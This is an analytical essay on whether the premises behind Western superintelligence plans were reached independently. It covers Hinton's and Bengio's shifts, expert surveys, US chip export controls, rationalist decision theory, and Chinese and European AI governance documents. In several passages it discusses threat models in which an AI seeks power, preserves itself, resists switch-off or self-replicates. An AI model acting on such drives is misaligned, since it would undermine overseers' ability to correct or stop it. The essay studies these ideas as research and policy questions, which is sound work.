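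Reanalysis also can't correct the error if METR's tasks don't represent real research. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real research often involves vague goals, other people and results that are hard to score. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. If success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to automated research, every forecast that extends the trend will be wrong in the same direction, whichever curve it uses. The AI companies have the best evidence on this, but outsiders have little access to it.

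People can draw different conclusions from the same data. Erdil and Kokotajlo both know Epoch's and METR's figures well but disagree about how likely an early intelligence explosion is. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added forecasting methods that use revenue and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up people's work. Revenue doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks, so it is a partly separate check, but it measures what customers will pay for rather than whether AI can do research.

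## Three routes to similar conclusions: deep learning, export controls and rationalism

The people who wrote the plans share books, colleagues, donors and figures, but this matters less to the extent that people reached the four premises from different starting points, and to some extent they did. Several scientists who had built neural networks came to fear them after seeing what language models could do. US officials restricted exports of advanced chips because the US was competing with China. Years before anyone had built a capable AI system, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the readers of his essays, who call themselves rationalists, had decided that superintelligence would be dangerous, mostly by reasoning about how an agent with goals would behave.

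Members of each group knew members of the others, however, so the dates of their contacts matter as well as their arguments.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues thought little of them. He thought the project might take a century to succeed, according to *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023). In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

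His experience with chatbots was part of the reason. He gave ChatGPT a joke he had written, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and was astonished when it explained that the space before "moron" suggested the addictive drug OxyContin. He argues that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word unless it understands the text.

Another part came from his own research. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes about him, transcribes an interview in which he says he was trying to design language models for analogue hardware, which would use much less power. An analogue network adapts to the quirks of the device it runs on, so nobody can copy what it has learned exactly onto another device. Identical copies of a digital network can run on thousands of machines, read different text, and then pool the changes to their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, while people have to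 pass on knowledge by talking and writing. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports the same two reasons. A talk abstract that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted concludes that digital systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

Neither reason depends on anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote, and few people were better placed than Hinton to judge either one. But both are about how capable AI will become. The control claim also needs a reason to think that a capable system would take power, and Hinton's is Bostrom's instrumental convergence in plain language. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he told Rothman.

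Hinton had met Bostrom eight years earlier at a Royal Society conference. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) described their conversation, and New Savanna's *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) reprinted the exchange. Hinton said that AI would arrive "No sooner than 2070". He was pessimistic about it because he expected political systems to use it against people. Elsewhere in the article, he remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

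So Hinton knew the argument in 2015 and did not think it urgent. He changed his date only when he saw better systems and understood an advantage of digital hardware, which is good evidence that he wasn't just deferring to Bostrom about dates. It is much weaker evidence that he wasn't deferring about control, because he already doubted in 2015 that people could control something smarter than themselves. In 2023 he mainly changed his view of when the problem would arrive, predicting, without much confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years. In 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

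Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same months. In a TED talk, he said that he and his colleagues had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", but now "it might be just in a few years". In blog posts from 2023, he explained that ChatGPT had mastered language much earlier than he expected, and that the main thing it still lacked, slow and deliberate reasoning, might not take long to add.

Bengio set out his argument about control in a May 2023 post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He assumed that brains are biological machines, so machines with human-level intelligence are possible, and that a computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, because computers have other advantages. If both assumptions hold, someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals by itself. Bengio argued that such a system might turn against people unless its goals strictly included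 their well-being, and that it might do so even if its designers meant no harm, because it could adopt harmful subgoals.

Bengio had more contact with AI safety than Hinton did. Both signed an open letter in 2015 on making AI beneficial, and in 2019 Bengio joined a public argument on Facebook with LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell about whether machines would try to preserve themselves. David Krueger, who had been warning about extreme risks for years, was a doctoral student at Bengio's institute in Montreal. In August 2023 Bengio wrote that he had begun to read more about AI safety and had concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He was therefore partly repeating a literature that began with the rationalists when he endorsed the control claim, but not when he endorsed short timelines, because he had known about that literature for years without accepting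 its urgency.

Neither man's reasons in 2023 involved chips or China. Bengio later took up part of the compute claim. In February 2024 he co-authored *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* with many others, mostly AI policy researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Managing Extreme AI Risks*, with its limited proposal to monitor supercomputers, appeared three months later. He probably got this part of the claim from the policy researchers.

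### What other AI researchers think

Hinton and Bengio are only two people, and LeCun, who has worked on neural networks for nearly as long, rejects their conclusions. Surveys give some idea of how many researchers took the same route. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey in a series by AI Impacts, a research group, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

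Respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it moved to 2047 in the next survey, and it is now 2042. Researchers therefore changed their views at the same time as Hinton and Bengio, as one would expect if they were all responding to the same systems. But by the autumn of 2023 many respondents would also have read the two men's warnings, so some of the change may have been deference to them.

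Even 2042 is much later than the dates in the plans. The same researchers, asked when machines could automate every occupation, gave 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to such similar questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats sensitivity to wording as a known fault of expert surveys, and adds that these surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the survey because their employers publish less than they used to. If their better view of current systems makes them expect faster progress, the survey's dates are too late.

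The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. This gives the control claim some support from people outside the safety field, but respondents weren't asked why the disaster would happen, and AI Impacts warns that experts may be poor judges of unprecedented events. When asked which scenarios for the next thirty years worried them, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. When more than 4,000 researchers were asked an open question in another study, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. People can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else, but the contrast suggests that many researchers don't think about the catastrophe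 until they are asked about it in a survey.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had an interest in the subject. Katja Grace, a member of the group, ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underrate the survey's method, partly because earlier reports described it too briefly. Nothing suggests that Grace slanted the questions, which have stayed nearly the same since 2016. But a survey on extinction and human-level machines exists because one of the three groups thought the subject important.

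Another survey, Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured more directly whether researchers had absorbed the rationalists' ideas. It asked 111 AI professionals, mostly academics, about their beliefs and which terms they knew. For "instrumental convergence", 63% of respondents, and 70% of academics, had never heard the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which doesn't fit these figures.) Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. At most 37% knew something about the term, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% held the belief without knowing anything about the safety literature's term for it beyond, at most, having heard it.

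That is the best sign of a separate route to the control claim, though a small one. Those respondents may have worked out the idea from how AI systems behave, or they may have got it from Hinton's interviews or science fiction. On this statement, the safety researchers in the sample differed little from everyone else, averaging 3.71 on a 1-to-5 agreement scale, compared with 3.35 for academics. The two groups differed far more on whether people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, with safety researchers averaging 1.29 and academics 2.93. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from one fellowship, so these gaps are rough estimates.

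Field also found that beliefs came in clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to think that people could switch it off and that warnings were exaggerated, and they knew the fewest safety terms. Field suggests that people worry less because they don't know the arguments, but worried people may simply be more likely to read them. The clustering calls for caution in measuring independence, because someone who accepts one claim from the safety literature is likely to accept several others.

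Researchers agree less about speed. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of frontier companies and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 listed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviewers had invited 182 people, and they found seven of the participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". Another ten came through recommendations or contacts at a training programme for safety researchers. In four interviews, participants brought up, unprompted, the length of task an AI can complete, the measure that METR made popular. The 25 interviews therefore cannot be counted as independent judgements by people new to the idea.

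*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, describes a similar split at a closed workshop in July 2025. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or an early plateau. Participants agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not that it was likely. They also doubted that new data would settle the matter, because each group would interpret the data with different assumptions about how research works. The paper describes the idea of an intelligence explosion as widespread at frontier companies but "almost unheard of" in many other circles.

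Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported in October 2026, 22.3% thought that it did, while 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small but useful because it is recent, and opinions from 2024 could be badly out of date. Expertise in deep learning has led many people to expect powerful AI sooner than they once did, but it hasn't led most of them to expect an intelligence explosion.

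### How the United States came to control chips

The US government wanted to control chips before it worried about superintelligence. In January 2017 a panel of White House science advisers warned that Chinese industrial policy threatened the American semiconductor industry. In 2019 the US government restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands not to let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, ship them to China.

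Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired it. Its final report of March 2021 described a contest with China for technological leadership. The report recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking by coordinating with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

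CSET supplied much of the detail. From 2019 to 2021 its analyst Saif Khan traced the supply chain for advanced chips and showed that a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea made the essential machines and parts. In 2020 Khan and his colleague Carrick Flynn argued for controls on those machines, partly to keep China dependent on imported chips. They wanted narrower limits on the chips themselves, aimed at uses such as surveillance and weapons.

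On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department went further, blocking sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of tools for making advanced ones. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips. The department argued that China used such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its population. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had told a conference run by the organisation Schmidt founded to succeed the commission that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

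None of these reasons concerns AI escaping human control. Wang calls the controls "mostly about competition with China" and argues that talk of a cold war over AI allowed people to present them as safety measures too. That is one commentator's interpretation, but the department's published reasons support the part about competition, and none of them depends on believing that superintelligence is possible.

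People who feared extinction from AI nonetheless took part at several stages. Jason Matheny, a member of the commission and the founding director of CSET, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and in 2007 had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He was a technology adviser in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Flynn had also worked at Bostrom's institute before he joined CSET, which Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. Khan moved from CSET to the White House staff. Tarun Chhabra, who had also been at CSET, directed technology policy at the National Security Council when the rules came out. He later joined Anthropic and testified on its behalf in favour of export controls.

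People worried about AI helped to write the analysis and held relevant jobs, but this does not show that their worry shaped the rules, because the government had been tightening chip policy towards China since before CSET existed. Matheny's and Flynn's views on extinction probably gave them a reason to study AI chips when few people in Washington did. That may have affected the choice of target, since officials could have concentrated on chipmaking tools or chips for phones. Many officials already agreed with them on the need to keep a lead over China.

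Chip policy in turn influenced people concerned about AI risk. The October rules showed that a government could identify the chips used for advanced AI and restrict their sale. AI governance researchers then proposed using the same tools, such as records of chip ownership and limits on large data centres, to verify safety agreements. Plan A's joint US–Chinese control of chips depends on many of the supply-chain facts that Khan collected to keep America ahead of China.

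The two communities had become hard to separate by 2026. Khan, who helped organise the workshop, co-wrote *When AI Builds AI* with Ryan Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen and others. Greenblatt and Larsen went on to co-write Plan A.

### The rationalists' argument

In 2000, when Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be moral. Over the next few years he came to think this was a mistake, because an intelligent system could pursue any goal its design gave it. His route started from neither experiments nor American strategy, and no new AI system prompted his change of mind.

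The argument he and his colleagues developed uses decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays for C, then B, then A again, and has lost three cents. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, one of which rules out such circular preferences, behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The rationalists expected that an AI capable of improving itself would remove its own inconsistencies, so they modelled a superintelligence as such a maximiser.

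Such a maximiser would have the drives Omohundro described, to keep running and to gather resources. Extra resources give it more plans to choose from, so its best plan is at least as good as before. Its goal would probably omit something people value, since nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. Yudkowsky combined this with Good's argument and concluded that the first such system might leave no time to correct a mistake.

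Rohin Shah, later a lead author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, published an influential objection in 2018. He pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility function rewards twitching, and it has no use for money or power. Consistency alone therefore does not make an agent dangerous. The argument also needs the agent to care about what happens in the world over a long period, and whether training produces such agents is an empirical question that decision theory can't settle.

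Yudkowsky made his argument before deep learning worked, so it was independent of deep learning but had no support from real systems. The rationalists expected a different kind of AI. They reached the control claim and the speed claim, but had no view about chips or China. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy data centres that broke limits on compute, by air strike if necessary. By then, large training runs had shown that compute mattered, and the United States had been restricting exports of AI chips for five months.

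### Which routes were separate

Rationalists may have influenced the scientists indirectly, by helping to create the companies whose systems persuaded them. Yudkowsky's organisation ran the conferences through which DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, writing that warned about AGI contributed to the creation of ChatGPT, which helped change Hinton's mind.

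That makes rationalism a cause of Hinton's conclusion, but not his evidence for it. Anyone could check that ChatGPT had explained a joke, and the explanation would have been equally good evidence if OpenAI's founders had never heard of Yudkowsky. The argument Hinton then used is less independent of rationalism. When he says that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek control, he is repeating an idea whose best-known advocate he had met.

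The table gives the route by which each group reached each claim, and a judgement of how many separate routes remain.

| Claim | Deep learning | Export controls | Rationalism | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Short timelines, from what language models can do; divided over an explosion | Not needed | Yes, from Good's argument | Two for powerful AI arriving soon; little more than one for an explosion |
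| Control | AI may soon surpass people, from direct evidence; it would seek power, largely from earlier arguments | Not needed | Yes, from decision theory | More than one, fewer than two |
| Compute | Larger training runs gave better models | A few firms control the supply of chips | Adopted later | Two, each covering half the claim |
| Two powers | Not needed | The starting assumption | Adopted later | One |

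Hinton's and Yudkowsky's views are most nearly independent on whether machines will soon surpass people. They expected different kinds of AI and relied on different evidence, and Hinton resisted the conclusion for years after hearing it. The plans make a stronger claim about speed, which involves an intelligence explosion. Scientists who signed the September 2026 paper on that subject were assessing a version of Good's argument, as Yudkowsky had been. Company staff have seen how much research their models do, so their belief has some support apart from that argument, but academics without that access are more sceptical.

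On control, the two routes share the step from capability to a desire for power. Some of Field's respondents believed in emergent drives without knowing the term, so the idea does occur to people outside the safety literature. That is a reason to give the scientists more credit than if they had only borrowed it. Wiener had also made much of the same argument in 1960. But LeCun, who has the same training as Hinton and knows the argument just as well, disagrees with it, so knowing what Hinton knows about neural networks isn't enough to make someone accept it.

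The compute claim has better support because people reached its two halves separately. Engineers learned that large training runs gave better models. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the compute in the largest runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Khan studied factories and trade and found that few firms can make the chips, which would be true even if nobody had built a language model. But the compute claim needs both halves, so someone who relies on Khan for the concentration of the industry still relies on developers to be right that frontier AI needs so many chips. If they are wrong, the mistake would affect the export controls, Plan A and MIRI's treaty.

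Hinton's argument about digital networks also counts against part of the compute claim. If people can copy a network's weights exactly onto other hardware, a government that controls the chips needed for training does not control where the finished model goes. Running many copies still takes a lot of chips, so chip controls are weaker but still have some effect.

The two-power claim has only one origin, and everyone who developed it was looking at China from Washington. The commission started from competition with China because Congress had asked it to advise on national security, while the rationalists and the scientists had reached their own conclusions without that premise. MIRI now wants the United States and China to lead its coalition, and the AI Futures Project puts those two governments in charge of the world's chips. Both use a picture of the world that came largely from officials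 and strategists to support a kind of cooperation that most of those officials never proposed. The picture may be right, since the two countries verifiably have most of the leading companies and much of the computing power, but the endorsements of MIRI and the AI Futures Project add little evidence for it.

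## The shortage of Chinese and other non-English plans

All nine plans are in English, and nearly all come from American, British or Canadian institutions. If someone in Beijing or Tokyo had read different sources and reached the same four premises, their plan would be valuable evidence for those premises, even if its recommendations were impractical. But none of the best-known Chinese, Japanese and European documents on advanced AI is an end-to-end plan.

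That doesn't show that no such plan exists. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that somebody has written a serious Chinese plan, and a 40% chance that English-speaking researchers would have heard of it if so. Hearing of none should lower your probability only to 38%. A plan in a party journal or a ministry's files could easily have escaped notice.

Chinese scientists did help write one of the nine plans. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and his colleagues Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks*. That plan does not make the two-power claim or specify an end state.

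### What China has published

The Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan proposes that countries work through the United Nations, share open-source technology, help poorer countries build digital infrastructure and test AI systems for risks. It lists areas for cooperation but does not give a sequence of steps that leads to superintelligence or away from it.

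The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published two months later, is closer to the control claim. It lists loss of human control among the risks of AI and sets out countermeasures. Regulators can use such a list without anyone deciding whether superintelligence should exist.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, wrote a risk framework for developers of frontier models in 2025. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a developer must not cross, much like the safety policies of Western companies. Like Google DeepMind's paper, it covers what a developer should do but not how the world should handle the transition to superintelligent AI.

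Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes an end state. He and his colleagues argued in 2025 that outside supervision would not be enough to keep a superintelligence safe. They want AI to develop something like empathy, while people and AI systems adjust their values to each other. Zeng calls this co-alignment and hopes it will produce a "sustainable symbiotic society". Co-alignment is a research programme, though, and governments and companies could not use it to decide what to do next year.

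The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on short statements. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Yao, Hinton, Bengio and others agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted governments to register large training runs. The statements propose limits on AI development but don't describe where it should end up.

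Chinese scholars of international relations have addressed the larger question more directly. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), by 肖, 孙 and colleagues, collects five essays on AI development and governance in China and the United States. In one, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University observes that China's strategy documents don't explicitly adopt the concept of AGI. He thinks the United States is on a "model-centred" path, concentrating resources in a few companies to advance the frontier, while China is on a "general infrastructure" path, spreading AI across industry and public services through computing networks, data systems and opportunities to try out applications.

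Lu sees risks in both strategies. The American one may lock the country into a single technical approach, and the Chinese one requires a lot of coordination and may be slow to produce breakthroughs. He thinks it is very uncertain whether anyone will achieve AGI. His essay compares the two strategies and does not propose a plan, but it is useful evidence because he knows the arguments for rapid progress and chooses not to rely on them.

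### Japan and Europe

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, focuses on the period after most plans end. In his programme on "post-singularity symbiosis", he assumes that superintelligence will arrive and may become more powerful than people, and studies how people could still live well alongside it. Like Zeng, he says more about the end state than about how to reach it.

European authors have written more about the transition itself. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, published in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026, find it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. They judge Europe underprepared and mainly recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which amounts to asking for a plan. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues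 (2025) had earlier published five scenarios for advanced AI, from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff, but did not recommend one.

The most ambitious proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), has 29 authors in Europe, Canada, India, South Korea and elsewhere. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues urge mid-sized countries, which they call bridge powers, to build frontier AI together. (Adrien Abecassis, of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the David Abecassis who co-wrote MIRI's treaty.) They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and doubt that any bridge power could keep up alone.

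Part of the case for pooling resources is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The proposal lays out a path to a group of countries with frontier models of their own, but it leaves open what anyone should do about superintelligence.

The table compares these documents with the four claims.

| Document | Speed | Control | Compute | Two powers |
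|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Absent | In part: risk testing | Absent | No: cooperation through the UN |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Absent | In part: one risk among many | Absent | Absent |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | In part: watches for autonomous AI research | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Zeng's co-alignment | In part: superintelligence, undated | Yes | Absent | Absent |
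| IDAIS statements | In part: would bar unapproved self-improvement | Yes | In part: registering large training runs | Absent |
| 肖 and colleagues | No: Lu considers AGI very uncertain | In part: a shared risk | Absent | In part: both needed, but no "G2" |
| Yamakawa | In part: assumes superintelligence, undated | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Negele and colleagues | In part: AGI plausible by 2030–2040 | In part: power could shift to AI systems | In part: Europe is short of compute | Yes |
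| Abecassis and colleagues | In part: human-level AI plausible soon | In part: aims for reliable AI | Yes | Yes, and wants to change it |

The control claim has the widest support, since every document makes it at least in part. The Chinese documents give almost no support to the compute and two-power claims. Europeans accept those two claims more readily, but as a description of Europe's own weakness.

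The European documents are also unlikely to be independent sources. Negele and colleagues cite METR's research and Epoch's data, and Abecassis and colleagues take their compute shares from Epoch. Negele and Lucia Velasco worked on both documents. Bengio co-wrote the blueprint. RAND, whose European arm published the preparedness study, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

### Why there are so few

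Authors outside the English-speaking world may not accept the premises of these plans. People who doubt that superintelligence is near have little reason to plan a transition to it. Lu's essay and Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* both fit this explanation. The latter describes AGI as less central for China's leading developers and AI as a means to other ends. President Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, a goal with no end point.

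The explanation works better for speed than for control. In April 2026 an American group visited Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that the group found common ground. Chinese experts who agree to such meetings are probably more worried than most, so the trip is weak evidence of how common the concern is. Surveys of whether the public thinks AI is beneficial are no better a guide, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still worry about losing control of it. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites figures showing that over 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans.

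China may instead be planning in private, though this would explain only part of the shortage. Its government publishes long-range plans for AI, including one from 2017 with goals for 2030, but would have good reason to hide its thinking about superintelligence from a rival. However, none of the nine plans is a government's, so the missing counterparts are plans by Chinese nonprofits, companies and independent writers.

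Chinese experts may also have less freedom to write such plans. Anyone who describes the whole path to superintelligence has to consider who would hold power at the end, and in China that means discussing the future of the Communist Party. Many also work closely with the state. The Tsinghua centre that published the five essays does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries. But neither censorship nor secrecy can explain why Europe and Japan also lack prominent plans.

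Researchers may have missed some texts. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* introduces Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who have been among the Chinese scientists most vocal about AI safety but have had less Western coverage than some others. Negele and colleagues restricted their core review to English-language publications.

Some of the people who describe Chinese debates to English readers work together. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied how leading Chinese AI thinkers founded their own safety institute. Oliver Guest also supervised *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a study of how Chinese media covered four Western essays, and Karson Elmgren commented on it. The two studies therefore aren't independent views of China, though both may be good. A search for Chinese reactions to English essays would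 also miss any Chinese plan whose author ignored those essays.

Europe is the best test of whether end-to-end plans are an English-speaking genre. European authors can publish freely, many of them read the English literature, and some think AGI may arrive within a decade. Yet they have asked for a preparedness report and proposed an industrial partnership rather than writing end-to-end plans. Such plans grew out of online forums, forecasting groups and donors that are mostly American and British. The leading AI companies are mostly American too, so a European who expects others to build superintelligence may reasonably concentrate on Europe's position.

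Doubt about rapid AI progress and limits on what people can publish both seem to contribute to the shortage of Chinese plans. We can't separate the two causes using published texts, because neither an expert who rejects the claim of rapid progress nor one who keeps quiet about it publishes a plan.

### Western plans in Chinese

Chinese readers know the Western plans well. The AI Frontiers study found 61 mainland Chinese items about essays by Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues, the AI Futures Project and Amodei. *AI 2027* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* each had more than 20 articles about it and probably over a million readers. About 85% of the items described an essay without endorsing or criticizing it.

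Editors often cut the political content. Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, and only 18% of those on Amodei's essay did. One financial news service translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. AI Frontiers attributes such cuts mostly to individual writers and editors, because the originals remain freely available in China. Chinese readers can therefore take in the speed and control claims without the two-power claim.

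Several Chinese articles about *AI 2027* called it a 76-page report when it has 71 pages, so some of the coverage was probably copied.

Bostrom's ideas reached China much earlier. A Beijing publisher brought out a Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* in 2015, so a Chinese scientist who warned about loss of control in 2025 could have been reading about it for ten years. Newer work also reaches Chinese writers. In October 2026 a Chinese technology outlet traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and illustrated it with Anthropic's internal figures, in an article that Sina carried. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, the first author in the collection by 肖 and colleagues, takes the two risks she stresses most, cyberattacks and biological weapons, from the international safety report that Bengio chaired.

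Chinese official documents may also draw on the literature behind the Western plans. Matt Sheehan's research, cited by AI Frontiers, describes how Chinese academics and journalists digest foreign debates and feed them into regulation. When a Chinese framework lists loss of control as a risk, it may partly be repeating that literature. New measurements count for more. If Shanghai AI Laboratory tests real models for deception or self-replication, the results are new evidence, even though the idea of testing for them came from elsewhere.

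### Predicting Beijing from Washington

The lack of Chinese plans matters most where Western authors have to predict what China will do. Plan A needs China to agree to a deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would agree because its leaders share American fears about the pace of change and can't rule out extinction, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would favour it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say Plan A draws on conversations with experts at American AI companies, experience at OpenAI, tabletop exercises, and discussions with policymakers and security experts, but they name no Chinese source.

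MIRI reasons that any agreement must accommodate both the United States and China because they are the leading AI powers. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It expects other governments to sign "once they understand AI risks better", with sanctions for those that do not. This prediction depends on foreign governments accepting the control claim.

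Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect rivalry, with China sabotaging an American project before it could produce a monopoly. Only six Chinese articles covered their strategy, the fewest for any of the four essays, though a state-backed think tank discussed it. AI Frontiers suggests that deterrence between the two countries is a more sensitive topic and interests Chinese technology readers less.

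These predictions conflict, but they share the assumption that Chinese leaders believe, or will soon believe, that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. A government that did not believe this would have little reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, and even less to risk a war by attacking another country's. If the assumption is wrong, all three plans would fail.

The assumption also has a history in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes American containment policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It also describes the defence contracts companies won as the idea of a race spread, including a $249 million deal for Scale AI in 2022. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. His commercial interest is a reason to want evidence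 from Chinese sources, though it doesn't make him wrong about China.

The essays by 肖 and colleagues include Chinese views relevant to these plans, although none discusses the plans by name. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing about AI and nuclear weapons, argues that the sensitivity of strategic weapons makes mutual openness difficult in the short term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust make dialogue harder still. He recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. Data centres that train the strongest models would be sensitive too, and Plan A would open them to the other side's auditors. Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that a shared understanding of risk is enough to stop the two countries from reacting to each other's suspicions, which weakens the argument that similar fears will lead to a deal.

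Xiao also warns that governments increasingly risk mistaking an AI system's failure for a hostile act. Qi shares this worry and proposes a narrow crisis channel for establishing whether an incident is real, how far it has spread and whether somebody has disguised it, leaving blame for later. If states routinely sabotaged one another's AI projects as a deterrent, they would have more reason to assume that any failure was an attack.

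Chip controls are another obstacle. An author at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American restrictions now target China's whole process of developing frontier AI, and that Washington has moved on to competing for dominance of the global AI ecosystem. Someone who holds that view might see tracking every chip as further containment. But Plan A would also give China a say in a chip supply that the United States now restricts, and that may be the plan's strongest selling point in Beijing.

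If Lu is right about the infrastructure path, a ceiling on frontier models might hurt China less than Western authors expect, but rules on ordinary computing could hurt it more. MIRI's treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities, which would be a problem for a country that wants computing throughout its factories and cities.

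Other countries may not behave as predicted either. Astral Codex Ten treats them as near-observers because none "really has the ability to do much with AI". Abecassis and colleagues believe bridge powers could jointly build frontier models within a few years, and want them to try. MIRI's treaty would have to stop that project or absorb it.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that Chinese agreement is likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with him, report that his team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress and would slow if American progress did. This order relies less on predicting what Chinese leaders will do and more on a factual claim about how Chinese companies build their models.

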